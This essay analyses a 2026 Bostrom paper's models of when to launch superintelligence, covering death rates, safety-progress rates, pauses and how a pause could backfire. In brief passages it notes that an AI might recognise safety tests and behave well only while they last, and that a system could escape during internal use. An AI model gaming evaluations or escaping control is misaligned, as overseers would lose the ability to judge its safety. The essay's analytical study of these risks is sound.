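Bostrom's 2026 argument for speed surprised some readers because he was known for defending delays of 10 million years. The argument is consistent with his 2003 paper, where the 10-million-year figure came from the impersonal view. In that paper he had already concluded that someone who cares only about existing people should balance speed against safety, and in 2026 he quantified that part of the argument. He cites the 10-million-year result in a footnote as an example of what the impersonal view implies. He also discussed whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence in another 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003).

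The two moral views may lead to the same choice between now and never, since a permanent ban could also be a disaster for someone who values the long future. If a future without superintelligence were worth half as much as one with it, then on the impersonal view, launching would be better than a permanent ban at any risk below 50 percent.

At Carlsmith's rates, a one-percentage-point cut in AI risk justifies a delay of about 1 year and 4 months if only people alive now count, and about 10 years on the impersonal view. Someone who gave the two views equal votes in a moral parliament would accept about 2 years and 4 months.

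## Nick Bostrom's model of how long to wait

Bostrom devotes most of the 2026 paper to the option most people in the debate disagree about, which is launching superintelligence later rather than now or never. He still counts only people alive today. In the basic model, if a launch now would carry a 50 percent risk and research removes a tenth of the danger each year, people should wait about nine years. Bostrom then argues that researchers will learn much more once they have the finished system, so he favours building it quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before putting it into wide use.

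### The basic timing model

Until launch, people die at a constant yearly rate m₀, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 40. After a successful launch they die at a much lower rate m₁, set at 1 in 1,400. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and shrinks as safety research advances:

P(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

If research removes a share g of the remaining danger each year, r equals −ln(1 − g). When the launch comes after t years, the average number of years people have left is

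E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) ÷ m₁

The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second counts the years after a successful launch, multiplied by the chance of living to see the launch and the chance that it goes well. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

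With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, r is 0.1054. The bracket comes to 0.5 × 0.1304 ÷ 0.0243, or 2.68. Its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing that by 0.1054 gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then the launch risk has fallen to 19 percent. About 21 percent of people have died waiting, but the chance of living to benefit has risen from 50 to 64 percent, and average remaining life has risen from 700 to about 910 years.

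The same result can be written as a stopping rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). This is close to Binder's rule, but it uses a person's chance of dying instead of humanity's. The table shows that risk level alongside some of Bostrom's results.

| Danger removed each year | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
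| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

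Very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch. If research removes only 1 percent of the danger a year, waiting kills more people than it saves unless the risk is above 69 percent. If it removes 90 percent a year, waiting is very worthwhile at first, but hardly any danger is left after two years. The best wait is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly, but still fast enough that waiting saves more lives than are lost in the meantime.

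### Why ordinary deaths decide the answer

The 9.4-year wait depends mostly on m₀, the annual death rate from ordinary causes. Adding Carlsmith's 0.1 percent a year for existential risks other than AI would shorten the wait only to 9.1 years, because m₀ is already 25 times as large.

But m₀ is too high for this purpose. At a rate of 1 in 40, 2.5 percent of people die each year, or about 205 million of today's population. The actual number is about 63 million. Bostrom gets the rate from an average remaining life of 40 years, which is reasonable, but most people now alive are young, and most of their deaths will come decades from now. A constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next ten years, where they count against waiting.

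With the actual rate of about 0.75 percent, the same formula gives a wait of 20 years instead of 9.4. If the rate has risen to 1 percent by then because today's population has aged, the wait is about 17 years. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years. This change matters more than most of the refinements in the paper, though Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

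Changing only the yearly loss, with the risk starting at 50 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, shows how far the answer depends on what one counts:

| What people could lose while waiting | Yearly rate | Best wait | Launch risk at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own lives, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Their own lives, at the actual rate | 0.75% | 20 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival, at Carlsmith's rate | 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |
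| Humanity's survival, counting natural risk only | 1 in 1 million | 103 years | 0.001% |

Two people could therefore agree completely about AI and still differ by more than 90 years on how long to wait, if one reasons from the low natural extinction rate and the other from Bostrom's death rate.

Life expectancy also changes little around the best date, so even a modest concern for humanity's survival can turn a very short pause into a long one. One reader of the paper assumed people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With Bostrom's death rate, a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, this moved the launch from 8 months away to 11 years away. Average remaining life fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk of killing everyone fell from about 19 to 6 percent.

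The best launch date also varies from person to person. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the same formula implies that someone with a 5 percent yearly chance of dying, typical of a person of about 80 in a rich country, should want to launch after about four years. Someone whose yearly chance stayed at 0.5 percent should want to wait about 24 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the idea that life beyond about 70 adds little, which would favour the young and a longer delay. He cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) in which most hospital patients over 80 would give up at most a month of their next year in exchange for excellent health.

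### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom next adds a yearly discount rate of 3 percent, then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, then allows for extra years to lose value as a life gets longer. Each column keeps the changes before it, and "none" means launching at once:

| Risk now, and share removed each year | Basic model | 3% discount | Life twice as good | Extra years worth less |
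|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50%, 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

In Houlden's economic model, a higher discount rate counted against a pause. In Bostrom's, it at first favors waiting, because most of the benefit of a launch is centuries away. At a 3 percent rate, 1,400 years of life are worth less than twice as much as 40, so launching early risks a lot for a much smaller gain. In the last row, people would wait so long that few of them would live to see the launch, which amounts to preferring an ordinary life.

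If a successful launch would also improve people's lives, the effect reverses, because impatient people want the improvement soon. But this can shorten the wait only so much. If the risk of a failed launch is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, waiting more than three and a half years would be justified even if success were infinitely good, because a failed launch would forfeit that outcome.

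For the last column, Bostrom uses a standard formula in which the value of a life grows with its length, adjusted for quality and discounting, raised to the power 1 − γ. He sets γ, the curvature, at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. A person with these preferences would accept an even chance of death only if surviving meant living more than two and a half times as long. These preferences add 1.7 years to the wait in the main example. The caution is still mild, since people would launch with a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

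### Building quickly and pausing late

In the model so far, people can launch at any time and safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom then splits the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until a system capable of full deployment exists. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and launch.

Bostrom expects only moderate safety progress in Phase 1, because the system researchers need to study does not exist yet. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, adjust it directly and use it to help with the research. He therefore assumes that progress is fast at first and slows as researchers solve the easier problems. In his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the following five years, and 2 percent a year after that. A risk of 50 percent would fall to 35 percent after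 3.6 months and to 26 percent after 1.3 years.

The table gives the best length for the pause in Phase 2 if progress is 10 percent a year both before the system exists and during the five-year stage. It uses the previous model's assumptions about the discount rate, better lives and curvature.

| Risk if launched today | System exists now | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
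| 5% | 3.6 months | 1.5 months | None | None |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | None |
| 50% | 4.1 years | 1.3 years | 1 year | 3.6 months |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.3 years | 3.6 months |

The same few numbers recur because they are the dates when Bostrom assumes progress slows. Across his eight scenarios, a pause is optimal under the model in 44 cases, and in 32 of them the pause ends exactly on one of those dates. The recommendation to pause for "months or a small number of years" therefore largely follows from the assumption that the burst of progress lasts that long.

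If people could also speed up Phase 1, doing so would often be optimal in the model. In the 50 percent row, with a system five years away, people who don't hurry wait five years, pause for 1.3 more and launch at a risk of about 15 percent. If they could have the system today, they would pause for 4.1 years and launch at about 20 percent. They would accept five percentage points more risk of killing everyone to launch a little over two years sooner. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

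The plan is dangerous if the pause fails. Developers who rushed to build the system and then launched it at once, perhaps because a rival was close behind, would do so at a 50 percent risk. Bostrom says that any lead a company has is only a few months. That might cover the first 3.6 months of a pause, but a pause of 1.3 or 4.1 years would need rivals to stop as well.

The model also assumes the finished system is harmless until launch, although someone could steal it, or it could escape or do damage while its developers use it internally. Gan's calculation, described earlier, favours pausing early rather than late, mainly because it includes that danger, whereas Bostrom's model leaves it out and assumes a burst of safety progress.

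### Does having the real system make it much safer?

Bostrom considers the burst plausible but gives no measurements for the rates he assigns to it. Past experience offers some support for a burst. Critics of a pause think alignment researchers achieved little before 2020, while they had no general models to study, and Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were still too weak for researchers to learn much from.

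But what researchers learn from access to the real system may not carry over to new situations. A superintelligence in wide use would meet situations that nobody had tested, so its safety may not improve as quickly as its test scores. Gan also points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes.

Bostrom's results depend heavily on the burst. In his tables, if a system is available now and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best pause is 4.1 years with the burst and 8.4 years if progress stays at 10 percent a year throughout. If developers expected the burst and launched after 4.1 years, but it never came, they would face a risk of about 33 percent instead of the 20 percent they expected. Without the burst, there would also be no reason to hurry to build a system that was five years away, because people would want to wait longer than that anyway.

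Bad news about alignment can also shorten the recommended pause. It raises the estimate of the danger, which favours waiting, but it can lower the estimate of how much research reduces that danger, which favours launching. If the risk is 50 percent and research removes only 0.1 percent of it a year, the recommended wait in the version with curvature is 1.9 years.

### If ordinary death rates change first

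Bostrom also considers what happens if death rates change once the system exists but before anyone launches it. The table uses the same assumptions as before, with the system available now:

| Risk if launched today | Death rate unchanged | Death rate doubles | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 | Same fall, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
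| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 3.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 50% | 4.1 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 4.8 years | 8.9 years | 22.5 years |

Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall. Near-superintelligent systems could spread biological weapons or help set off a war, whereas new medicines must pass trials and then reach billions of people. But the table's unchanged rate is 2.5 percent, and the actual rate is 0.75 percent. At the actual rate, the best pauses would lie between those in the columns for an unchanged rate and for a fall to 1 in 1,400, even without a medical breakthrough.

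People could change their plans before death rates fall. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait to launch as would die in less than ten years at today's death rate, because the rate would stay at its current level for five years and be a tenth of that for the other 45.

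Bostrom gives no probability that ordinary medicine will improve, so his main tables in practice assume that it will not. DaystarEld, one of the readers who complained about this, pointed out that Bostrom models safety progress more carefully, with four stages and eight scenarios.

### Letting safety tests decide

In the last model, people do not know how risky the system is. The starting risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20 percent, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, people update their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or keep working.

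If a system is available now and progress follows the faster of the two later rates, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years under a fixed plan to an average of 4.2 years, and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. With tests, systems that started at a 1 percent risk launch after about 1.6 years, and those that started at 99 percent launch after about six. With slower progress, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent.

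Bostrom concludes that people should plan to respond to evidence rather than settle on a date in advance. That is good advice for a pause of any length, but the tests in his model are weak. They can expose a terrible system, but one with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes a test four times out of five, and only about five tests take place in the first 6.3 years. The model also assumes that test results reflect how dangerous a system is, whereas a capable AI system might recognise a real test and behave well only while it lasted. People would then become more confident with each pass, even though they were no safer.

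### How a pause could backfire

These models treat the launch date as something people can simply choose. Bostrom acknowledges that they cannot, and lists ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A supporter of a pause answered most of them in a comment on the paper:

| Bostrom's concern | The pause supporter's reply |
|---|---|
| A pause comes too early, seems pointless and makes people less willing to pause later | Possibly true in 2023, but unlikely in 2026 |
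| Bad rules add bureaucracy without safety; work moves underground, abroad or into the military; countries cheat | These describe a failed pause and do not show that going faster is safer |
| A recession makes people pessimistic and more hostile to one another | The economy is far from dependent on such advanced AI |
| People stay exposed to existing AI and other dangers for longer | Nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so it may add more danger than it removes |
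| Enforcement leads towards totalitarian rule | Governments control nuclear, chemical and biological materials without it, and large data centres are no harder to control |
| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | A real pause would cover both, and would last until there was agreement on safety |
| The campaign polarises people, or drives some to violence | Bostrom's own paper is not helping |
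| AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers | This is already happening, and campaigners are not to blame |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | It would end when the world agreed that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking |

The commenter did not answer two further concerns. Warnings that go unheeded could discredit the people who gave them if no disaster follows, and calls for a pause could make governments see AI as a strategic prize and compete harder for it.

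The reply about failed pauses is the least satisfactory, because nobody can simply choose a successful pause. Suppose a good pause would cut AI risk from 20 to 10 percent, while a botched one would raise it to 25 percent. Trying is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in three. Barnett's argument about falling prices suggests that the reply about control is stronger today than it would be after decades of cheaper computing. A rule that everyone must agree before the pause ends could itself make the pause permanent.

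Bostrom suggests how that might happen even if nobody wanted it. Whoever controls the launch might always prefer to wait a little longer, just as a swimmer can keep putting off getting into cold water. This is especially likely if the people in charge are never very old or very sick. Another reader feared that the model itself had this flaw, and that someone who reran it each year would get the same delay every time. That doesn't happen in the basic model as long as research is lowering the risk, because the rule is to launch at a fixed level of risk, and each year brings that level closer.

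The risk of a pause going wrong also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom finds the idea of a leading company pausing voluntarily while it is ahead relatively attractive, since this needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. A government ban could last too long or push the work into the military. A strict worldwide ban could avoid some military competition, but would be the most likely to become permanent because development could not continue anywhere. He sees more promise in a limited deal, such as the United States and China both suspending large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

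### What the two sides would have to agree on

Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent. The paper's advice to reach advanced AI quickly fits that description. But if the risk is 50 percent or more and safety progress is 10 percent a year, the optimal delay in the basic model is nine years or longer, which is more than many campaigners have asked for.

People who agreed on how soon superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it is, the two disagreements Colbourn names, could still disagree about how long to wait. In Bostrom's model, someone who puts the risk at 80 percent would want to wait 4.6 years if research halved the danger each year, 14 years if it removed a tenth or a hundredth each year, and not at all if it removed a thousandth. People would also need to agree on whether most of that progress comes before or after the finished system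 exists, and whether anyone could then hold back from launching it.

If the risk is 5 percent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the basic model recommends launching immediately, even at the actual death rate. Someone with that risk estimate, which is close to Barnett's, would support a pause only if they expected much faster safety progress or gave some weight to future generations.

The death rate should be the easiest of these numbers to settle, since statisticians publish it every year, and the rate of safety progress is the hardest. Supporters and opponents of a pause could at least agree in advance on what would count as progress. For instance, they could require that a new training method improve behaviour both in its developers' own tests and in audits the developers did not design.
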